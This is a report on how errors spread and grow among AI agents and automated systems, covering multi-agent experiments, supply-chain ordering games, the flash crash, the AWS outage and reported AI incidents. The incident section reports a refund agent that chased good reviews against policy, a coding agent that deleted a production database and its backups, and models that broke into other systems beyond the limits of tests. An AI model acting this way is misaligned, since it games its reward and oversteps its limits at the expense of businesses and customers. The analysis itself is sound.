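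β also varied from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. If it measured only how readily an agent accepts what it reads, it should have stayed about the same. One possible reason is that the equation treats messages from four neighbours as four independent chances, whereas an agent that ignores the codeword in one message may well ignore it in the others.

Xie and colleagues later fitted the equation to runs in which they had deliberately inserted meaningful falsehoods. In two mesh frameworks β was 0.36 and 0.27, fairly close to the codeword figure. The equation fitted these runs less closely, with a typical gap of roughly 17 percentage points between the predicted and observed share of agents, compared with 4 in the codeword mesh. The researchers describe their growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis and do not offer it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

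### An outdated notice in six frameworks

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six common frameworks and gave the first or central agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. The business equivalent would be an agent mistaking an old status for a current one.

Every agent adopted the notice in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89 per cent did in the sixth, LangChain. The error moved down the chains one agent at a time. In teams with a hub, it spread to all the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in the meshes it reached every agent within three message steps. Several teams included an agent to review the others' work, but these reviewers did not reliably stop the spread.

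These results probably overstate the danger from an ordinary misreading, because the researchers planted the notice in an agent's standing instructions. Developers write these instructions to define an agent's job, and language models learn to give them special weight. An ordinary misreading lacks that authority because it first appears in one agent's interpretation of a message, alongside other information that may contradict it.

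The same researchers also tried a weaker starting point, stating a false claim plainly in an ordinary message. The claim almost never reached the team's final product in most combinations of framework and task, but it did so 47 per cent of the time when a MetaGPT team worked on multi-step mathematics problems.

A real misreading in a business probably falls between these two cases, the standing instruction and the stray false statement. The stock agent's request for another pallet was a normal order from a genuine sender, and the manufacturer's agent had no particular reason to question it.

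### Errors that start at a hub

How far an error spreads can depend more on where it starts than on its content. Xie and colleagues planted an error in either the hub or one of the workers in LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a hub. An error planted in the hub reached 100 per cent of the agents in both frameworks, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7 per cent in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. Workers in these teams communicate mainly through the hub, so a worker's error spreads little further unless the hub accepts it.

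The equation can't explain a gap this large if every link has the same β. With the β of 0.67 from the codeword test, a hub would usually adopt a worker's error within a round or two and then pass it to everyone. In practice, the two directions seem to work differently. Workers are supposed to carry out the assignments the hub sends them, while the hub has some reason to assess the results they send back.

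If this also holds in business systems, a supervisor agent that misreads a customer's order is much more dangerous than a worker that makes the same mistake. The supervisor turns its misreading into instructions for several agents at once, and each of them may follow those instructions perfectly.

### The growing burden of late correction

An error is easiest to correct before other agents have built on it. Xie and colleagues intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step of a staged software project and measured how much erroneous material had already accumulated, counted in "polluted rounds". The averages were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 respectively.

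These figures measure the backlog at the moment of correction, so they show how much more a late correction has to undo. They don't prove that late corrections fail, because they would rise even if every correction worked immediately. By the sixth step, other agents may have turned the original error into assumptions, code and test criteria that all agree with each other. An agent that compares the correction with the project's documents may then conclude that the correction is the mistake.

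The manufacturer's forecast would become harder to fix in the same way. Right after the forecasting agent misread the chart, someone could fix it by changing one number. Once the other agents had acted, someone would also have to correct the purchase orders, the factory schedule and the truck bookings.

### Checking messages between agents

Xie and colleagues also built a checking layer, software that sits between the agents and inspects each message before delivery. A language model first splits the message into separate claims. A smaller program then compares each claim with a record of claims the layer has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to the sender for revision, along with the conflicting evidence.

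Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The layer's fastest mode delivers these claims with a warning label but keeps them out of the confirmed record. A balanced mode searches for outside evidence when such a claim comes from a hub or another influential agent, and the strictest mode does so for every uncertain claim.

The researchers tested the layer on three frameworks by deliberately inserting falsehoods. On average, it kept the falsehood out of the final product in 89 per cent of runs in the fastest mode, 93 per cent in the balanced mode and 94 per cent in the strictest. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, the figure was 32 per cent. Some of the layer's results were weaker than its averages. In one LangGraph test the fastest mode succeeded in only 58 per cent of runs, and in another all three modes succeeded in 77 per cent.

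Detection did little good unless the layer could also block messages. When the researchers removed the blocking step from the strictest mode, the layer succeeded in only 3 per cent of runs, compared with 2 per cent without any protection. Knight's warning e-mails had the same weakness because they were not connected to the router.

Blocking has a drawback too, because it can halt the work. Two rival methods kept the falsehood out in more than three-quarters of runs, but produced a result that was both clean and usable in only 11 and 16 per cent. The checking layer did so in 88 to 93 per cent, but took more time and computing. Its strictest mode needed about 218 seconds and 58,000 tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) for each usable result, compared with 92 seconds and 13,000 tokens for self-review.

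The layer suits factual errors better than misreadings because it needs a reliable source to compare claims with. The researchers supplied their own knowledge base for the tests, but no reference source could show which unit the café chain meant when it ordered "12". The layer would have a better chance of catching a later claim that the café's demand had risen twenty-four-fold, if it had access to the café's past orders.

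### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors do not always spread. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported claims became less common as text passed along a chain of agents. The agents wrote about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for weaker factual support. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement.

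Across 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The average gain, or ratio of last score to first, was 0.64. Factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

They also traced how individual claims changed from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35 per cent of them and weakened another 19 per cent, while 21 per cent stayed as unsupported as before and 7 per cent got worse. Another 11 per cent disappeared. In about 4 per cent of cases, an agent damaged or removed a claim that had been right. Some of the improvement therefore came from agents saying less, which may be harmless in an essay but is harmful when an order loses its delivery date.

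Part of the fall also comes from the choice of model for each position. To six decimal places, the average score for first answers matches GPT-5.3's overall average, and the average for third answers matches LLaMA-3-70B's. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, and LLaMA, which had the best score of the three models, always went third. The average would therefore have dropped from first to last even if the agents had ignored each other.

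Another test, which varied the order of the models, helps separate the two effects. Chains ending with LLaMA finished at 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it answered first, so reading other agents' answers does seem to have helped it, but by about 0.09 rather than the 0.15 in the headline result. Accuracy stayed at about 0.79 when GPT-5.3 went last, so the loss of accuracy may be due more to LLaMA than to the length of the chain.

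### What an agent needs to correct an error

The two sets of experiments differ in what the agents could check. A model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can compare it with what it learned in training. Jamshidi and colleagues also gave every agent the original question, so none had to rely on the previous agent's version of the task. In the outdated-notice experiment, the agents could not tell from general knowledge whether a particular data source had moved, and the notice carried the authority of an instruction.

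The scores for different subjects fit this explanation, though they cover all the answers and do not measure correction directly. Answers about photosynthesis and DNA had the best support, with scores of about 0.27. Those about black holes and the Roman Empire had the weakest support, at 0.49 and 0.47.

Business misreadings usually concern facts that no model could have learned in training, such as what a customer meant on a particular morning. An agent can correct such an error only if the company gives it other evidence. The manufacturer's procurement agent might have noticed the tenfold error if it had received the original chart as well as the forecast. The message "oat milk, 12" was itself ambiguous, so the stock agent would have needed the café's past orders or a way to ask the buyer.

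### Hubs as checkers

A hub can broadcast its own errors, but it can also catch its workers' errors, which is the subject of a theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026). Suppose five agents work on separate parts of a job, each has a 2 per cent chance of error, and one uncaught error spoils the result. The job then fails about 9.6 per cent of the time. If a hub sees all their outputs and catches three-quarters of the errors, the failure rate drops to about 2.5 per cent. The calculation assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the hub's detection rate stays roughly constant.

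Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested hubs and other arrangements in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They report "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that work independently, 7.8 for a mesh, 5.1 for a hub whose workers can also contact each other, and 4.4 for a hub alone. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because a single agent already failed 53 per cent of the tasks and no team could fail even twice as often.

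The figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the agents' text. For finished tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio of team errors to single-agent errors at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The 17.2 for independent agents also can't describe an error passing from one agent to another, because those agents exchanged no messages and a final program joined their answers together. The amplification measure did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had accounted for other features of the teams.

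Their other results support checking less strongly. Teams whose agents checked each other's work, either through a hub or in discussion, made an average of 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams of independent agents made 4.6 per cent more. But overall, a team with a hub completed 46.3 per cent of tasks, almost the same as a single agent's 46.6 per cent, and used far more computing per success.

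The study also recorded coordination failures, which include misinterpreted messages, conflicting assignments and records that no longer match. The rate was 1.8 per cent with a hub and 3.2 per cent in a mesh. It rose to 12.4 per cent when workers under a hub could also message each other directly. Direct messages bypass the hub, so a worker may receive one version of a task from the hub and another from a fellow worker.

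### Different models, same mistakes

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Using models from different developers does not guarantee this, because their mistakes can overlap. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that wrong answers followed systematic patterns across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) then examined these patterns on a much larger scale.

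Researchers compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the match rate was 42 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent expected by chance.

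Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Upgrading both a worker and its checker may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to catch. When the researchers used one model to judge others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The scores in *Hallucination Cascade* rely partly on a language model's judgement, so they also warrant some caution.

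These models were tested on exam questions rather than business messages, and most of them are now old. But a second opinion may be even less useful for ambiguous messages. When a multiple-choice question has three wrong answers, two mistaken models can choose different ones, and their disagreement reveals an error. If an order for "12" can mean only cartons or cases, there is just one wrong reading, so two agents that both misread it will agree.

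## How do agents that react to each other turn a small error into a large one?

When two agents react to each other, each one's output becomes the other's input, and an error can grow with each exchange. Two booksellers on Amazon produced an unusually clear example in 2011, apparently using conventional pricing software.

### A $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by Peter Lawrence. Fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, and the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, as Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

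Eisen kept watching and worked out the rule behind each price. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they doubled roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

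Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen presumes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and needed a markup to cover buying one elsewhere if a customer ordered. Each program treated the other seller's price as information about the market, but that price mostly reflected the program's own price from the day before.

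This loop was slow. At 27 per cent a day, the price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to its peak, and someone at either company could have noticed and changed it on any of those days. Nobody did so in time, so the machines still determined how fast the price rose.

### Gain above and below 1

The booksellers' loop had a gain, or growth factor per pass, of 1.268. A loop's gain is the product of the reactions of all the agents in it, so a company can't work it out from its own rule alone. Profnath's rule would have lowered the price by 0.17 per cent a day if the rival had matched its price, but the price would have kept rising if the rival had added a markup of even 1 per cent.

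A gain below 1 makes each new error smaller, but the total can still be large. Suppose a mistaken order for 10 cartons triggers another for 5, then one for 2.5, and so on. The gain is 0.5 and the orders add up to 20 cartons. With a gain of 0.9, they add up to 100. In general, an initial error of size e adds up to e/(1 − g), where g is the gain. When g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it, such as an empty bank account or a person who notices the price and steps in.

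### Orders mistaken for customer demand

Errors also grow from one company to the next in supply chains. A shop's orders to its wholesaler usually vary more than its sales, the wholesaler's orders to the manufacturer vary even more, and so on up the chain. This is the *bullwhip effect*, which researchers studied in human-run companies long before AI agents existed.

Unlike the oat milk error, the bullwhip effect can occur even when every order is clear. A supplier sees a larger order and concludes that customers are buying more, but part of the increase may come from the shop adjusting its own stock.

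Chen and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, calculated how large the effect must be under a common ordering rule. The shop averages its sales over the last p periods, then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L times that average plus a safety margin. L is the delivery time in periods plus one. Simchi-Levi, a co-author, sets out the steps in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*.

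Suppose L is 2, p is 5, and a shop sells 10 more cartons than usual in one week. It orders 10 extra to replace them. Its five-week sales average also rises by 2, which raises its target stock by 4, so it orders 14 extra in all. Five weeks later, the busy week drops out of the average and the shop orders 4 fewer than usual, although sales have been normal since.

These two reactions, 1.4 times and 0.4 times the original change, determine the variance of the orders, a standard measure of how widely they swing. Because variance depends on squares, it grows by 1.4² + 0.4², or 2.12. The general formula is:

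variance of orders ÷ variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The factor of 2.12 is a lower bound on the growth in variance because changes in the safety margin can add more variation. It assumes that sales vary independently around a stable level and that the shop can return surplus stock for free. If three companies in a row use the same rule, and each sees only the orders it receives, the variance grows by a factor of at least 2.12 × 2.12 × 2.12, or about 9.5. At a factor of 9.5, the last company's orders swing about three times as widely as the shop's sales.

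Sharing the shop's sales forecast with every company helps only partly, lowering the corresponding figure for three stages from about 9.5 to 6.3. Companies no longer mistake each other's stock adjustments for customer demand, but each still bases its target stock on a forecast that moves with every unusual week.

*The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect*, by Michna, Nielsen and Nielsen, found in simulations with random delivery times that companies' reactions to those times could cause a bullwhip effect on their own, even when customer demand was constant.

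### AI agents in the beer game

Researchers often use the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, to study how small errors grow. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they decide how much beer to order, and they pay for surplus stock and for orders they can't fill. Only the retailer sees customer demand. Deliveries take about two weeks, and players often forget beer they have ordered but not received. They then order it again, which makes their supplier's shortage worse and delays deliveries further.

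A 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue, described in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), found that sharing stock information reduces the swings among human players but does not eliminate them. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of AI agents. The same language model played all four positions, in 32 games of 20 periods for each set-up. Customer demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 units, in a pattern that never changed. In some games, each agent also saw the stock levels and unfilled orders of the other three.

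| Model in all four positions | Median order variance without sharing | Median with sharing | Mean without sharing | Mean with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 31.4 | 13.7 |

Sharing reduced the swings for every model, though for GPT-4.1 the reduction was not statistically significant in one of the two tests. The medians fell by 10 to 41 per cent and the means by 31 to 56 per cent. A few extreme cases raise the means, so sharing seems to have helped most with the most erratic ordering. Even with sharing, the median variance stayed above that of customer demand (about 6.7). A simple fixed rule that followed recent demand showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect in the same game, so the language models did worse on this measure than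 older automation.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares the orders that each agent placed in the same week across 30 runs of the same 25-week game, with identical customer demand and instructions. With the small model Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly changed from run to run, but the distributor's and the factory's varied a great deal, and more so as the game went on. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip". The variation persisted when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the agents were creating it themselves.

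A company that tests agents by average cost alone could miss unusually expensive runs. Without any special preparation, Qwen-3 4B cost 77 per cent less on average than teams of Georgia Tech students who played under the same conditions, and GPT-5 mini cost 33 per cent less. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 8,644, against an average of 3,927, and a company that tried it only a few times might not see a run that expensive.

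Long and colleagues also found that sharing live customer demand lowered total costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model, though cost savings are only indirect evidence about swings. Sharing stock levels or goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, which conflicts with the results of Jiang and colleagues. The two teams used different models and patterns of demand, and either could explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, a company can't assume that more data will reduce the swings and would have to test each kind of data. Both studies also used models that are now at least a generation old, in a game with one product and four agents.

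### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of trading programs reacting to each other is the US market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, share indexes that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The programs involved were conventional software. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* reports the investigation by staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch published an edited summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

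At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The group's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the group had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

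High volume usually suggests that a market has enough buyers for a seller to trade more without moving the price much. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell quickly but hold few contracts at any time. They bought some of the early contracts and soon began to sell them. With few other buyers left, they then traded the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

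The selling program had sold faster as trading volume rose, which could create a runaway loop. In a simplified calculation, if each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would respond by selling 0.09 × m more. Once m was above about 11, each contract sold would lead the program to sell more than one further contract, and its selling would keep growing. Ordinary investors who bought contracts to keep would not generate that much trading, but fast traders reselling the same contract a dozen times would.

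At 2:45:28, after the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price stabilised and began to recover. The timing strongly suggests that the pause helped. The selling program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose rapidly, so its sales could not push the market down once there were enough buyers.

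### Rival explanations of the crash

Later researchers have questioned how much the feedback between these programs mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. In slides on *The Flash Crash*, the researchers concluded that these traders did not cause it, and emphasised the size of the sale instead. The firms that normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale, so the price had to fall until other buyers stepped in.

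This work is not fully independent of the official account, because the researchers had worked for the CFTC and an early version of their paper informed the staff report. Their finding is also compatible with a feedback loop. An agent can follow the same rule every day without causing harm until another agent's rule makes the loop they share amplify changes more strongly, as happened when profnath's rule interacted with bordeebook's.

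Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several other explanations. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of trouble hours before the crash in a measure of market makers' risk of trading with better-informed people. Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the prices of E-Minis and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Nanex, a market data company, claimed that the mutual fund group placed only orders that waited for a buyer, which would have put less direct pressure on the price. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the group's orders were of a type that trades immediately at the best available price.

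Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, a shortage of buyers, and then the large sale. The staff report makes a good case that the selling program misread volume as a sign of willing buyers, but it doesn't establish how far prices would have fallen if the program had sold at a steady pace.

### Ways to lower the gain

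A shorter delay between an order and its delivery reduces the bullwhip effect, because a company doesn't have to forecast demand as far ahead. In the earlier example, cutting L from 2 to 1 lowers the minimum factor by which variance grows from 2.12 to 1.48 per stage, and from about 9.5 to 3.2 over three stages. Making the agents act less often only slows the error's growth. If the two booksellers had updated their prices weekly, each cycle would still have added 27 per cent, but people would have had seven times as long to notice.

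Damping means responding to only part of a change, or averaging it with older information. Doubling the number of periods in the shop's average from 5 to 10 changes the result as much as halving L, because the formula depends only on the ratio of L to the number of periods. Damping also slows the response to real changes in demand.

Having an AI agent answer the same question repeatedly and use its most common answer is less useful. Long and colleagues had each agent do this with 10 or even 100 answers per order, but orders still varied widely from run to run. They attribute this to faults in the model's approach, such as overreacting to unfilled orders, which can recur in every answer.

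Further training on simulated supply chains worked much better, reducing the average cost for Qwen-3 4B from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. All four agents used one model that had learned from results at every position. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each position on its own costs alone, the swings shrank only slightly and extreme orders continued. Separate training would be much easier for independent companies to arrange, since they wouldn't have to share their results.

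Shared data is most useful when it gives agents a reference point that their own actions can't change. Used copies of *The Making of a Fly* were listed beside the million-dollar ones, but neither seller's pricing rule seems to have factored in the used prices. If bordeebook had set its price halfway between its usual marked-up price and a fixed reference of $135, the loop's gain would have been about 0.63 and bordeebook's price would have settled near $185.

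Limiting how strongly an agent can react can help even if the agent still misunderstands the signal. When Long and colleagues capped each agent's orders with a fixed budget, total costs fell by 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 3 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, which had ordered more sensibly to begin with. The budget stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing a huge order and passing its overreaction up the supply chain.

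Limits can also make a loop worse if many agents reach them together. On 6 May, as the E-Mini price collapsed, many firms' programs for trading individual shares paused automatically so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms then left the market. Each had a good reason to stop, but because they left, there were fewer buyers and prices fell further. Some of the remaining orders traded against placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000.

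## What has gone wrong so far in businesses that run AI agents?

It is hard to find a well-documented case of AI agents misreading each other and causing a cascade in a working business. Companies have published detailed accounts of cascades in conventional automation, and many short reports describe trouble with a single AI system. The few stories of an error passing between AI agents come mostly from people describing their own work, with no outside check.

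### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, many services began to fail in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of the same automated program and mentions no AI agents.

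The system maintained DNS records, which tell computers the numerical addresses behind a name. The records that failed were for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan of which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, picked up these plans and applied them to one DynamoDB address after another. The copies worked independently so that the system could keep going if one failed.

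Before it started on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slow Enactor picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99, and is then delayed. Meanwhile the Planner writes 40 more plans, and a second Enactor applies plan 140 everywhere. The slow Enactor finally reaches DynamoDB's main regional address and writes plan 100 over plan 140. The second Enactor then runs its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 140, including plan 100, which is now in use.

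This sequence removed every numerical address behind DynamoDB's regional name at 11:48 p.m. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The slow Enactor made a mistake similar to that of the sales agent who promised 30 pumps based on an old stock count. The Enactor's check gave the right answer, but that answer was out of date by the time the Enactor acted on it. Separately, the clean-up rule wrongly assumed that old plans were no longer in use.

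Much of what followed happened without any further misreading. Programs that depended on DynamoDB stopped working because they couldn't connect to it. One of them managed the physical servers behind EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. It had to check in with each server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it, and without DynamoDB the leases expired. Engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., but the program then had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries made the queue longer. It didn't finish renewing them until 5:28 a.m., after engineers had limited incoming work and restarted some of its machines.

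Later that morning, AWS's load balancers began misreading some healthy machines as faulty. Load balancers share out traffic among machines and use automatic health checks to decide which machines can take it. EC2 could start virtual machines again, but their network settings arrived late, so some checks failed even though the machines were healthy. The system removed those machines from service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and sometimes removed them again. This switching overloaded the health checks and delayed them, which set off an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of use. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m.

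AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid answers, so the site didn't bypass it. The site acted on those answers and locked out legitimate users.

AWS's account of its own failure is the strongest public evidence that automated systems can misread each other's state and pass the consequences on. It gives times and causes for each stage, and some of the details are embarrassing.

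### Repairs that make things worse

Practitioners worry that AI agents will damage systems while trying to fix them. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at a hearing technology company, describes an agent that restarts an unhealthy service, then makes matters worse by acting further on its first mistake. She presents this as a scenario, not an event she witnessed.

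Joe Vaccaro, a Cisco executive, opens SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) with a similar story, which is hypothetical. One agent doubles a database's capacity. A second agent sees the extra capacity as waste and starts to merge databases, while a third sends more traffic through them. Two minutes later, the database layer is down. Vaccaro writes that this kind of failure is "already happening", but his three real examples involve older automation. One is the AWS outage. In another, a permissions change at the internet company Cloudflare produced duplicate data. The duplicates made a settings file too large, though it was still valid, and another program correctly rejected it.

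Both scenarios are plausible because conventional repair programs have already behaved this way. During the AWS outage, failed health checks led automated systems to shut down machines that supported Lambda, a service that runs customers' code. EC2 still couldn't reliably start new machines, so Lambda ran short of capacity. When login credentials expired on the machines behind Redshift, a data analysis service, another program tried to replace those machines. It couldn't get new ones either, and some customers' Redshift systems stayed down until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after engineers fixed the original fault.

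### Incidents that involved AI

A drinks manufacturer produced hundreds of thousands of excess cans after it introduced new holiday labels. Its AI system did not recognise the labels, treated them as a sign of an error, and kept ordering more production. John Bruggeman, head of information security at the IT company CBTS, described the case to the American broadcaster CNBC. *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV, repeats CNBC's account.

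This resembles the oat milk example more closely than any other reported incident, but the account omits the manufacturer, the date, and the reason an apparent error would lead to more production. Perhaps the system did not count cans with unfamiliar labels as finished stock. Each new batch would then have left the apparent shortage unchanged, much as Knight's router kept sending orders because it received no signal that they had been filled. It is also unclear whether the system used a language model, or whether its orders misled suppliers.

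The same report includes a case IBM discovered, in which a customer service agent began approving refunds outside company policy. After such decisions earned it positive reviews, the agent started to pursue good reviews instead of following the policy. It misread customers' pleasure as a sign that it was doing its job well. The case involves no other agent, so the harm came from one agent repeating its mistake.

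In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task and reports a 30-hour outage. The summary is AI-generated, so it is a weak source for the cause. The failure harmed customers who relied on the platform, but no second agent acted on the first one's mistake.

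A person can also pass on an AI system's error. Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that its root cause was an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice, not faulty code written by AI.

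After nine months and reports of inaccuracies, Starbucks dropped an AI tool that counted stock such as milk and syrups (Fortune, 2026). A wrong count could easily trigger a wrong order, as in the oat milk example, but Fortune does not report any wrong orders at Starbucks.

### A contract error that passed through four agents

In the interview *Reliable AI systems begin with well-structured communication between agents*, software engineer Kapil Verma describes an early test of a supply-chain system he built. One agent made a "5 percent parsing error" when it extracted data from a contract. The error passed through three more agents and changed the final price by 30 percent. The system kept running and produced a financial record that looked correct.

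Verma doesn't explain what the 5 per cent measured. If the extracted amount was wrong by 5 per cent, the error grew sixfold, or by a factor of about 1.8 at each of the three later steps. But the figure could also mean that one field in twenty was wrong, in which case the two percentages cannot be compared. His account is also uncorroborated, and the error occurred in testing, before it could affect a real contract.

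Verma adds that a review agent once caught another agent confusing a storage price per terabyte with a price per exabyte, which is a million times as much data. The system sent the dispute to an authoritative source or a human reviewer before anyone signed the contract.

He also calculates that a chain of six agents, each right 90 per cent of the time, will be right only 53 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that no agent corrects an earlier agent's error, but agents sometimes did so in the experiments with essay-writing chains.

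Verma also observes that an agent can take 10 to 15 minutes to work through a task, and that several agents sharing a memory may start from the same snapshot of it. In the AWS failure, a check became outdated only because one program was unusually slow, whereas an AI agent's information has time to go out of date during every ten-minute task.

### Comparing the incidents

The table runs roughly from the best-supported account to the weakest.

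| Incident | Who reported it | AI agents involved? | Was there a misreading? | Did the error spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS outage | AWS, about its own systems | None mentioned | Yes, an outdated check | Yes, to many services |
| Starbucks stock counts | Fortune, with company confirmation that it dropped the tool | An AI counting tool | Inaccurate counts | None reported |
| Amazon retail outage | Wharton, citing Amazon | An AI tool | An engineer relied on inaccurate advice | Yes, through a person |
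| Contract price | Verma, about his own system | Yes, four | Yes, of a contract | Yes, through three more agents, in testing |
| PocketOS deletion | OECD, in an AI-generated summary | Yes, one | Reportedly, of a task | To customers, but not to other agents |
| Improper refunds | Știrile ProTV, citing CNBC | Yes, one | Yes, of customer reviews | None reported |
| Extra drinks cans | Știrile ProTV, citing CNBC | An AI system of unknown type | Yes, of labels | To production, and perhaps further |

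Only the contract error clearly passed from one AI agent to others, and the only evidence for it is one person's account. The first mistake was about a document, not another agent's message. The later agents then relied on a figure that the facts did not support, so the case is a cascade of misreadings in the broad sense.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. These well-known incidents affected real companies, but they do not belong in this list because TechTarget describes agents that went beyond the limits of a test, not business agents that misunderstood each other.

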